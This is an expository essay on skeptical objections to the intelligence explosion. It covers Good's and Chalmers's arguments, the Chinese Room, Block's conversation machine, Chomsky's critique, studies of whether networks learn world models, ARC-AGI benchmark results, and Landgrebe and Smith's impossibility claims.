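# Skeptical Objections to the Singularity: Imitation, Understanding and the Design of Better Minds

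## The argument for an intelligence explosion and where skeptics resist it

The Singularity, or "intelligence explosion", is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence climbs rapidly from about the human level to far beyond it, because each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The case for expecting one is a short argument from the 1960s, and skeptics have disputed almost every step. Some say that AI has mostly copied what skilled people do, and that nobody, including its builders, understands how it works. Others grant that machines may overtake us but doubt that a better mind could design a still better one, or that such improvements would compound for long.

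### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition that some later quotations omit. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

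Much of this follows from the definition, since a machine that beats every person at every intellectual task also beats every person at designing machines. The claim that it can design a machine better than itself needs a further argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies in *The Singularity*. People built the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. It is a better designer than people, so it can design something better than their best, and therefore better than itself. By similar reasoning its successor can do the same, but Good's definition guarantees only that the first machine designs better than its makers. For every later machine, one has to assume that more intelligence brings more skill at design.

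Good expected that building an ultraintelligent machine would require understanding. In an earlier version of his argument, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton or better. People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. In 1965 he still held that the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to know more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He guessed that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and declined to guess what principles its successors would use. Present AI runs on artificial neural networks, as he guessed, but it fits his requirement of understanding badly, because its builders have come a long way without a theory of why their networks work. Skeptics have based an objection on this.

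Writers also use the word "Singularity" in other senses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), separated three schools. The school of accelerating change, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself. Its strong form adds that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when an invention will arrive. The "event horizon" school holds that nobody can predict what minds smarter than their own will do. It comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), which describes a point at which "our models must be discarded". The third school is Good's. In its strong form, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, a process Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction.

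The strong claims conflict, because anyone who extends a hardware trend to 2099 is predicting what Vinge thought unpredictable and assuming a steady pace that an explosion would break. Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity", which is the sense used from here on. A slowdown in the doubling of chip speeds would therefore count against Kurzweil's curves but leave Good's argument largely unaffected.

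### Three premises and a speed explosion

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which step fails. He distinguishes three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. Greater-than-human AI is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (His labels are AI, AI+ and AI++.) The premises are then:

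1. *Equivalence*: there will be human-level AI before long.
2. *Extension*: if there is human-level AI, greater-than-human AI will follow soon after.
3. *Amplification*: if there is greater-than-human AI, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters", and together the premises imply that superintelligence will arrive before too long. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that the intelligence of very different systems can be compared, which his definitions require. He also stipulates that behaviour alone is the measure of intelligence. This sets aside the worry that a machine might act intelligently without having a mind, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

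Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These timescales are cautious by the standards of the field. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, and Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a Singularity would occur by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. A skeptic who points to missed dates is therefore right about several forecasters but has not addressed Chalmers's argument.

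The time frames still matter. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to the paper, complained that its conclusion was too weak because IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade, culture also develops, and such growth would eventually reach any level. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that three points a decade makes 90 points in 300 years. That might yield greater-than-human intelligence by today's standard, but it falls far short of the gap between a person and a mouse.

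A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war. Others are motivational: people or machines may not want to create a successor, or may act to stop others from doing so. Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as "anything that would prevent a Singularity" because that would make his conclusion almost empty. His narrower definition still shields the argument from many objections. If governments banned the research and the ban held, there would be no Singularity, but his conclusion would remain true. He admits that resource shortages are a borderline case, since a shortage could count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the capacity never existed. A skeptic who expects chips or electricity to run short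 should say which is meant, because the argument has a false premise if the capacity never existed but remains sound if the shortage is a defeater, even though no Singularity occurs.

Chalmers keeps all this apart from a *speed explosion*, in which machines become faster without necessarily becoming more intelligent. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the idea in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave it a compact form in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are human-level machines running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

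2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

and infinitely many doublings fit inside it. After ten of them the machines run 1,024 times as fast, with about a day and a half of the four years left. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent, as in the example Chalmers uses to join the two explosions, then ten generations multiply intelligence by only about 2.6 (1.1 to the tenth power). Almost all of the early drama comes from speed.

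Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite version, and thinks that both quantities could still go far past the human level. A more ordinary difficulty is that the total time stays finite only if the steps shrink quickly enough. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra speed and every step would last two years. A fixed delay in each cycle would also keep the steps from shrinking enough. With a three-month wait, for manufacturing say, forty doublings would take at least ten years however fast the designers thought, which is still very quick but not an explosion in the sense of the series.

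### Where the objections fall

The objection that AI copies without understanding applies to both the equivalence and extension premises. A machine that only reproduces what skilled people did, with no model of how things work, may fail on unfamiliar problems, in which case it never had human-level intelligence. Or it may match people and then stop improving because it has nobody better to copy. The builders' ignorance is a separate objection to extension. Chalmers supports that premise by supposing that human-level AI will come from an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. But people who do not know why their system is intelligent may not know how to improve it.

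Showing that AI is built by copying cannot by itself refute equivalence, though, because Chalmers's main argument for equivalence also relies on copying. He argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, which will result in human-level AI. He also argues from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight, but in his reply he gave that argument a secondary role. So the skeptic has to say what is wrong with the particular copying that AI developers do. A plausible answer is that present models copy what thinking people wrote down, whereas a brain emulation would copy the organ that did the thinking. The strength of that answer depends on how developers train the models.

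They begin with the prediction of human text. A language model is a neural network, which can be treated here as a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers cut an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed them to the network. At each position, the network gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token the writer used, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An algorithm then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts of chemistry, so the network's ability to predict comes from these adjustments. This is imitation learning in a pure form, since the standard of success is always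 what a person wrote. Where the writer made a mistake, a model that expected the right answer gets a higher penalty than one that expected the mistake.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and uses a different standard. Developers have the model attempt each task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the numbers so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. When the scores come from human preferences, or from a second model that predicts them, human judgement still sets the target. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests. No human solution needs to exist, and a method that no person would have tried earns full reward if it works. But the model's early attempts draw on what it learned from human text, and if it never succeeds at a task, developers have no success to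 reinforce.

The objection about imitation therefore applies closely to text prediction but rather poorly to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. A skeptic can still argue that the later training only selects among things the model had already learned from people, which is a testable claim.

Other objections target amplification rather than the first two premises. One is that a more intelligent system may be no better at designing intelligent systems. This would contradict what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Another is diminishing returns, where each further unit of research effort yields a smaller improvement than the last. The AI researcher Drew McDermott put a version of this to Chalmers, observing that if gains shrink exponentially, their total approaches a limit.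 A third is that human intelligence may already lie near the maximum possible, leaving little room for improvement.

Skeptics also point to bottlenecks, which are inputs or steps that more and better thinking cannot speed up. How much a bottleneck matters depends on the type of intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a software explosion, which needs only better software, from one that also needs better chip technology and from a "full-stack" explosion that needs more chip production too. Training a new model involves the shortest delay and building new factories the longest. The slowness of building factories is therefore a serious objection to a full-stack explosion, but a skeptic of a software explosion would have to find some other bottleneck.

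These objections are independent, and a skeptic needs only one of them to succeed. On Chalmers's time frames, however, a skeptic who argues only for a delay has to show that it would last decades.

### The skeptics and what they need not believe

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 replies to Chalmers's paper, and Chalmers grouped them by their view of the claim that a Singularity is likely. About four endorsed it, and about eleven leaned towards it or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly skeptical and about seven were wholly skeptical. These groups total 25 and omit the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote on consciousness. The eight AI researchers split in similar proportions. Two, McDermott and Igor Aleksander, were outright skeptics, and six were on the other side to varying degrees.

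This count should not be read as a poll, because the journal solicited the commentaries, Chalmers sorted them himself, and everyone wrote before the present kind of AI existed. The count is less informative than his remark that only three of the seven outright skeptics, McDermott, Selmer Bringsjord and Arkady Plotnitsky, engaged his arguments in detail. None of the 26 concentrated on the proportionality thesis, though he suspected that the whole case might depend on it.

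The replies also show that a skeptic can concede a lot and still reject an intelligence explosion. McDermott allowed that there could be greater-than-human AI and doubted only that it would lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that speed and numbers might then have much of the same effect, and asked his readers to picture a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. A skeptic could accept even that. Vinge, who believed in the Singularity, similarly described a world without one, in which people had very powerful hardware but could not push it further because they had failed to automate its design. He thought such a period would look like a golden age.

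A skeptic about the Singularity can still think AI is dangerous. A machine can help someone build a weapon, or put many people out of work, without ever designing a successor. Skeptics may also be pessimistic about the future for other reasons. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) found Chalmers's reasoning faulty, and thought the most serious problem was that human life might end long before anyone created a Singularity.

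## Whether a machine that performs well must also understand

In his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A common objection is that a machine could give all the right answers without understanding any of them. "Understanding" has two meanings, which people in this debate often confuse. It can mean a meaningful grasp, where words stand for something to whoever uses them, perhaps as part of conscious experience. It can also mean a working model, a representation of how something operates that is accurate enough to predict the effect of changing one part. An engineer with a working model of a bridge can tell which beam would fail first if the load doubled. A program that predicts this equally reliably also has a working model, whether or not it has conscious experience.

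Designing a better machine seems to require a working model. It is much less clear that the designer must also grasp meaning, which is the subject of the best-known philosophical argument against machine understanding.

### Searle's room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. His example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about stories. A reader told that a man stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger was burnt will infer that he did not eat it. Schank's programs could make this kind of inference using stored information about restaurants.

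Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English, which tells him what symbols to hand back in response to what other symbols. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches contain a story and questions about it, the symbols he hands back are answers, and the rulebook is a program. In time nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The argument is then:

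1. A program consists entirely of rules for manipulating symbols by their form.
2. A person could follow any such rules for Chinese, and give a native speaker's answers, without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

One reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the scratch paper, understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and since he still would not understand a word of Chinese, neither would the system. This last step is weaker than it looks, because a person can contain something with a property that the person lacks. The man's failure to understand Chinese therefore does not prove that the program he is running does not understand it either. Searle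 complains that his opponents assume the system understands, but his own case relies heavily on the intuition that it does not.

Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, or having it simulate the neurons of a Chinese speaker. Searle replies that the man in the room could run the robot without knowing it, since the camera would just send him more symbols. For the simulated brain, he imagines the man opening and closing valves in a vast network of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse. This system gives the right answers, but Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If he is right, the brain emulation in Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI could reproduce everything a person says without understanding any of it. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards people as thinking machines, and he allows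 that an artefact with the causal powers of a brain could think too. He denies only that running the right program is enough to make a machine think.

Even if Searle is right that the Chinese room understands nothing, its answers are still as good as a native speaker's, because the thought experiment stipulates it. If the people outside passed in a question about how to design a better computer, the room would return the sort of answer a Chinese-speaking engineer might give, and they could build from it. A machine that understands nothing could therefore take part in an intelligence explosion.

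In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, J. Mark Bishop uses the Chinese Room to argue against the Singularity. He combines it with arguments that computers lack consciousness and mathematical insight, and infers a "humanity gap", meaning that a person working with a future AI will always be more powerful than that AI alone. The Chinese Room cannot support this conclusion, because a gap in power would have to appear in the output, and the room's output has no such gap. Bishop's argument from the physicist Roger Penrose is more relevant. It holds that mathematicians can see the truth of certain statements that a given consistent formal system cannot prove. That would be a real shortfall in performance, but Bishop acknowledges that critics have disputed the argument at length. He also cites an experiment in which an imperceptible change to a picture caused an image-recognition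 network to misclassify it. This evidence is more useful because it concerns how a network behaves when its input changes.

### Block's list of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. He imagines every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because there are finitely many words. A large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them in a machine. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The person replies with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with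 A, B and C, and so on.

Block assumes that such a list could exist in principle and that a machine using it would respond sensibly to anything a person might type. But he says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because it only retrieves what its programmers put there. It follows that the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

Block uses a story about chess to answer the complaint that he is just changing the meaning of "intelligence". Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, a trick he found in a comic book. Anyone who learns this will stop crediting Jones with the brilliance, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already takes some account of where a performance comes from. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, denies that this argument rescues his conclusion and argues that the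 machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Block also considers whether the machine could exist. He takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes arbitrarily that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences in the hour. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He argues that the machine need only be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That may be fair for his purposes, but the number of conversations matters a great deal in an argument about machines that people might build. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers could not store nearly that many, so when it replies sensibly in a conversation nobody has had before, it must be doing more than looking the conversation up.

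A machine that performs well might still be doing something rather shallow. Block suggests a more feasible hybrid, combining a smaller store of conversations with a set of tricks. His example of such tricks is Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that looked for words such as "father" and returned stock questions about them. Skeptics of present AI usually worry that it is something like this hybrid on a huge scale.

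Unlike Searle's room, Block's machine would be useless for an intelligence explosion. Its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes, and they would also have had to think of any design it printed.

### Prediction and explanation

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argue that language models are shallow. They distinguish describing and predicting from explaining. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, because of gravity, and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They say machine learning describes and predicts but posits no causal mechanisms or physical laws. They call even a successful prediction of the motion of bodies pseudoscience if it does not use laws such as Newton's.

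Their linguistic example is "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. A program that had learned from "John ate an apple" and "John ate" might take it to mean that John will not talk to someone. They argue that people avoid this mistake because they have an unconscious grammar, while a program relies only on resemblances between sentences.

Linguists call the knowledge behind a person's use of language competence and the use itself performance. Noam Chomsky used that distinction to answer his critics in an interview by Mirfakhraie (2023), *ChatGPT and human intelligence*. He said that young children know far more of their language's principles than their performance shows, and that they acquire them from sparse evidence, whereas language models scan astronomical amounts of text. More fundamentally, he claimed, the models do just as well with "impossible"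 languages that no child could acquire in the normal way. A theory that fits what happens and what cannot happen equally well explains neither. His opponents included the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the linguist Daniel Everett, who both thought that models that learn language without built-in grammar show that innate principles are unnecessary.

This objection combines two charges. The first is that a language model is not a theory of how people acquire language. That could be true even of a machine that far outperforms every linguist, just as an aircraft can fly without explaining how birds do. This charge also depends on a claim about impossible languages, and Chomsky describes no experiment for that claim in either the interview or the essay. The second charge is that the models have no working model of what they talk about and only predict how text continues. If so, they should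 fail when a question requires knowledge of the mechanism and not just the pattern. Only the second charge threatens the argument for an intelligence explosion, and it can be tested.

### What Chalmers's replies concede

The first of Chalmers's two replies to such objections is to stipulate that only behaviour and dispositions to behave count. This concedes the question of understanding for the sake of argument. It also counts Block's machine as intelligent, which is odd but harmless if nobody can build one. Chalmers must still show that a machine would have the required dispositions, and a high score on familiar questions is weak evidence of how it would behave in unfamiliar cases, which matter most for designing something new.

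Chalmers's second reply was to the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who objected that AI would leave out understanding. He answered that the argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout. Emulation and evolution give reason to expect machines with human-level understanding, and extendible methods give reason to expect machines that exceed it. Those machines could then create systems with even greater understanding.

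This concedes more than it seems to. If "understanding" means a meaningful grasp, Searle will reject the first step, because he thinks an emulated brain would not have one. Chalmers holds on separate grounds that duplicating a brain's computational structure would duplicate the mind, so the substitution works only for readers who accept that view. If "understanding" means a working model, the substitution is much easier to defend, because a faithful emulation of a physicist would make the same predictions as the physicist about what happens when something changes. But this supports only emulation. If machine learning is to be the route, Chalmers would also need to show that training a network to predict text, or anything else, produces a working model.

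### Planets without gravity

Early evidence that prediction can produce something like a working model came from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. They trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the first network's internal activity, and it largely succeeded. When they altered that activity to correspond to a different board, the predicted moves changed to match the new board.

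Probe results can be misleading, however. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that researchers may be able to recover several different descriptions of the world from a network's activity, and a probe cannot show which of them the network is using. In Othello, probes also gave different results depending on whether researchers recorded each square by colour or relative to the player whose turn it was.

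Vafa and colleagues instead tested behaviour, by looking at how a trained model extrapolates from a little new information. In Othello, many different sequences of moves lead to the same board. The experimenters assign each board a 0 or a 1 at random, train the model briefly on a small set of sequences with these labels, and ask it to label new sequences. They repeat this with many random assignments. There is no correct answer for a board whose label was not in the training set, but a model that bases its labels on the board should usually give the same label to two sequences that end in the same board, and often give different labels to two that end in different boards. They need both measures because a model that answered 1 to everything would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

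In their main experiment, they simulated solar systems using Newton's laws, choosing masses, positions and velocities at random to aim for orbits like those of known planets around other stars. They recorded each simulation as a sequence of coordinates at regular intervals, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next positions. *From Kepler to Newton (2026)*, a follow-up study, reports that this work used up to 20 billion tokens of training data and a network about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

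The transformer predicted orbits very accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples, since the force follows from the masses and positions, but this one predicted the force poorly. They also used symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to recover the law behind those predictions. The resulting formula was not Newton's and made no physical sense. It also varied with the sample of solar systems, which suggests that the model had learned many rules of thumb instead of one law.

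In Othello, the networks tested tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. That is enough for the training task, but it doesn't distinguish between different boards that allow the same moves. The flaw mattered in practice, since models that scored better on these tests also did better when retrained for new tasks that depended on the true state.

This is good evidence for Chomsky's distinction, because the networks accurately predicted the motion of bodies without learning the law of force. But these were fairly small networks that learned only from coordinates, and it would be a mistake to apply the result to much larger models trained on physics textbooks and rewarded for solving problems. The result also did not establish why the networks failed. *From Kepler to Newton* addresses that question, and argues that a transformer's inductive biases, its built-in preferences for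 some patterns over others, guide which model of the world it learns. If so, the failure comes from a particular design that people may be able to fix, and skeptics cannot use it to show that prediction can never lead to a law.

Large language models have shown a similar gap in their use of language. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested whether several models could define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time, but often made mistakes when they had to recognise, write or edit an example. A short exam is a reasonable test of understanding for people, because someone who can explain a rhyme scheme perfectly can usually produce one. It is less reliable for a system whose errors do not follow the human pattern. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so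 their error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the warning about exams still applies.

### Learning what one was not taught

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it already is. The measure takes account of the system's built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to the new tasks. A system that needs a million examples to learn a game is less intelligent, on this measure, than one that starts with the same knowledge and needs ten. Block's machine would score zero, since it has a stored answer for everything and learns nothing. The definition can therefore exclude the machine without appealing to inner understanding, but only by taking account of what its builders put in.

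Chollet devised a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with the definition. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that links each pair and apply it to a new grid. Early language models did very badly, but by July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified a score of 98%. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, used harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places the system in small interactive environments without instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of these environments. The best score among leading models at release was about 0.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July.

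In September the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that passes it each observation, carries out its actions and manages how much of the earlier record it can consult. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported both scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike and which the foundation uses for comparisons. The higher score comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the record.

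Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the better score to use depends on what one wants to measure. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models. If OpenAI's features help with long tasks in general, then the model and its software together form the system that would do any design work, and the 99.9% score describes that system better. If the features mainly suit this test, some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote them, as it does with Block's programmers. Either way, it is no longer plausible that such systems fail whenever they meet something unfamiliar. The test environments are small, though, and a wrong move in them has minor consequences, unlike a mistake in an experiment on a large AI system.

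### A system that knows every recipe

An invented case helps show the kind of understanding that matters for successor design. A hypothetical system, R, can reproduce every published recipe for training a language model. Each recipe specifies, among other things, the mixture of text, the shape of the network and the size of each adjustment during training. R can write the code, run the training and obtain the published result, and it can describe the purpose of each component in the words of the original paper. But it can only guess what would happen if one component changed and the others stayed the same.

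Suppose a recipe has 20 components with five options each. That allows 5²⁰ recipes, about 95 trillion, of which the published ones are a tiny sample. Changing one component of the best recipe gives 20 × 4 = 80 variants. Suppose four of them are improvements. R has to try variants at random, so it will need about 16 training runs on average to find the first. A rival with a working model whose suggestions succeed half the time will need about two.

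The difference grows when components interact. If an improvement requires changing two components together, R has 3,040 variants to try, because there are 190 pairs and 16 ways to change each. If four of those variants are improvements, R will need about 608 runs on average to find one. The rival will still need about two, provided its model covers the interactions and half of its suggestions still succeed.

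The figures are made up, but they illustrate what R is missing. Making R conscious, or making its words meaningful to it in Searle's sense, would not reduce the number of runs it needs. The rival could be a Chinese Room and still need only two runs. R's problem resembles that of the transformer that learned orbits, which could continue a familiar pattern but had no law to apply when the question changed.

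R could still produce a better system by searching blindly, as evolution did. That may be good enough when a trial takes seconds, but when each trial means training a large model for weeks, running 608 of them could be hopeless. So the lack of a working model blocks successor design only when trials are slow, and even then a partial model that beats guesswork may be enough. Human designers also depend on partial models, since they have no general theory of why their networks work and settle many choices by experiment.

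## Whether builders can improve an intelligence they do not understand

The extension premise is that human-level AI will soon lead to greater-than-human AI. It assumes that the builders of AI will get past the human level using partial models and experiment. Some skeptics reject the premise because they think nobody can deliberately improve on a mind without first knowing how minds work.

### The case that theory must come first

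Igor Aleksander stated this objection most plainly in 2012. As Chalmers summarises it, designing a system more intelligent than people requires complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. The objection is appealing because someone who wants to give a machine a better memory than ours has to decide what it should store, what it should forget and how the rest of the system will use what is left. Psychologists cannot yet answer such questions even for people, and a change that looks like an improvement could easily make the machine's reasoning worse.

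Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, go further and argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in eight steps, which come down to these:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
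3. Emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. So human-level AI is impossible, and so is the Singularity.

"Complex" here describes systems whose parts and boundaries change, which depend on their context, and which are "non-ergodic", meaning that averages over many cases do not show how one case will develop over time. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate this with a gamble. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances, so wealth grows on average by 5% a round. If a huge number of players each start with £100, their average wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but a typical player, who wins half the rounds and loses half, ends with about 52p. Landgrebe and Smith think that human behaviour and its surroundings are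 also non-ergodic, so a model's low error on past data does not guarantee that it will predict the future accurately. Faster computers would not help, because they can only run models that people already have, and there is no adequate model of a complex system.

The gamble does not show this, because it is non-ergodic yet one line of algebra describes it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that it does not generalise to real complex systems, so they need a separate reason for step 4. Rapaport argues that they have shown only that no *known* mathematics will work. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt, but they offer no such proof.

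Step 2 looks weaker still. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, points out that no model can predict exactly where a particular hurricane will come ashore, but people can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, someone who wants a machine with human-level intelligence needs a new instance of that kind of intelligence rather than a replica of one person. Simon adds that training neural networks is itself non-ergodic and sometimes close to chaotic. Since people do train them, these properties do not by themselves make a system impossible to engineer.

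In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) claimed that the behaviour found in human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically. But a language model is a mathematical function, and it holds conversations. They now call such systems partial models of a complex system. That seems fair, but an intelligence explosion requires a machine that is good at design, and they have not shown that a partial model could never be good at design.

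### Evolution and emulation

Evolution is a counterexample to Aleksander's claim. It produced human intelligence without any theory of psychology, so a mind can arise without anyone understanding how it works. Chalmers infers that people, who have some foresight, should be able to create one much faster.

This inference is less secure than the counterexample. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in their commentary on Chalmers's paper, noted that intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets. Anyone who wonders about it must live on one of those planets, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Signs of intelligence in octopuses, which evolved separately from us, are better evidence, though only for a much lower level of intelligence. Hawley (2022), in *The Robots Are Coming*, reports that Landgrebe and Smith also question whether what evolution did is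 evidence of what human engineers can do. Evolution therefore shows that a theory of intelligence is not strictly necessary, but it remains unclear whether people could succeed without one in less than geological time.

Chalmers also replies that people could emulate a brain by brute force without knowing why its workings produce intelligence. Researchers could then develop the theory by experimenting on the emulation. Landgrebe and Smith answer that an exact simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and that nobody can model even a single-celled archaeum, in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact. But Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith also object that a simulated brain would follow just one of its possible courses and would not predict its surroundings. But both points are equally true of the original person, who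 can function despite them.

Brute force still requires some science, because the people copying the brain have to know which details they can leave out. Chalmers guessed that it might take a century to simulate cells and their connections well, another century to capture whatever else matters in the brain, and a third for the body and environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

### Methods that people can extend

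Neither reply goes beyond the human level. For that Chalmers relies on extendible methods, which by definition people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. His argument for the extension premise is then:

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces it, people will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield greater-than-human AI.
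4. So, absent defeaters, human-level AI will soon lead to greater-than-human AI.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition, so the argument depends on step 1. Some ways of making intelligence clearly fail the test. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds every day, but as Chalmers observes, getting better at it does not produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation fails because improving an emulation only brings it closer to the original. A crude emulation of an average physicist might be less intelligent than the physicist, and a perfect one would be only as intelligent.

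Emulation could still help indirectly. People could run the copies faster, set thousands of them to work on AI, or alter them and see what happened. Chalmers therefore weakens step 1 to say that human-level AI will come either from an extendible method or from one that soon leads to one. Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that a small, finite amount of extension is enough, since this premise only requires getting from the human level to somewhat above it.

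The weak point is the word "easily", because whether people can easily improve a method depends partly on what they know about it, and Aleksander disputes how much they know. Chalmers thought machine learning would qualify as easy to improve because people could improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

Present training resembles emulation in that it first aims to reproduce what people wrote, but it also resembles evolution, because nobody designs the mechanism that its many small adjustments produce. These adjustments are less blind than mutations, since the algorithm calculates which direction of change will help. Later training by reinforcement is even closer to evolution because it rewards success instead of resemblance to human writing. Whether such a system can exceed its human examples is a separate question. Builders can change the scale, data and algorithm of training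 without knowing what the network has learned, which is the feature Chalmers wanted.

### What scaling has and has not explained

The best-known argument for proceeding this way is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat programs that tried to encode the understanding of strong players. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but in the long run it held progress back.

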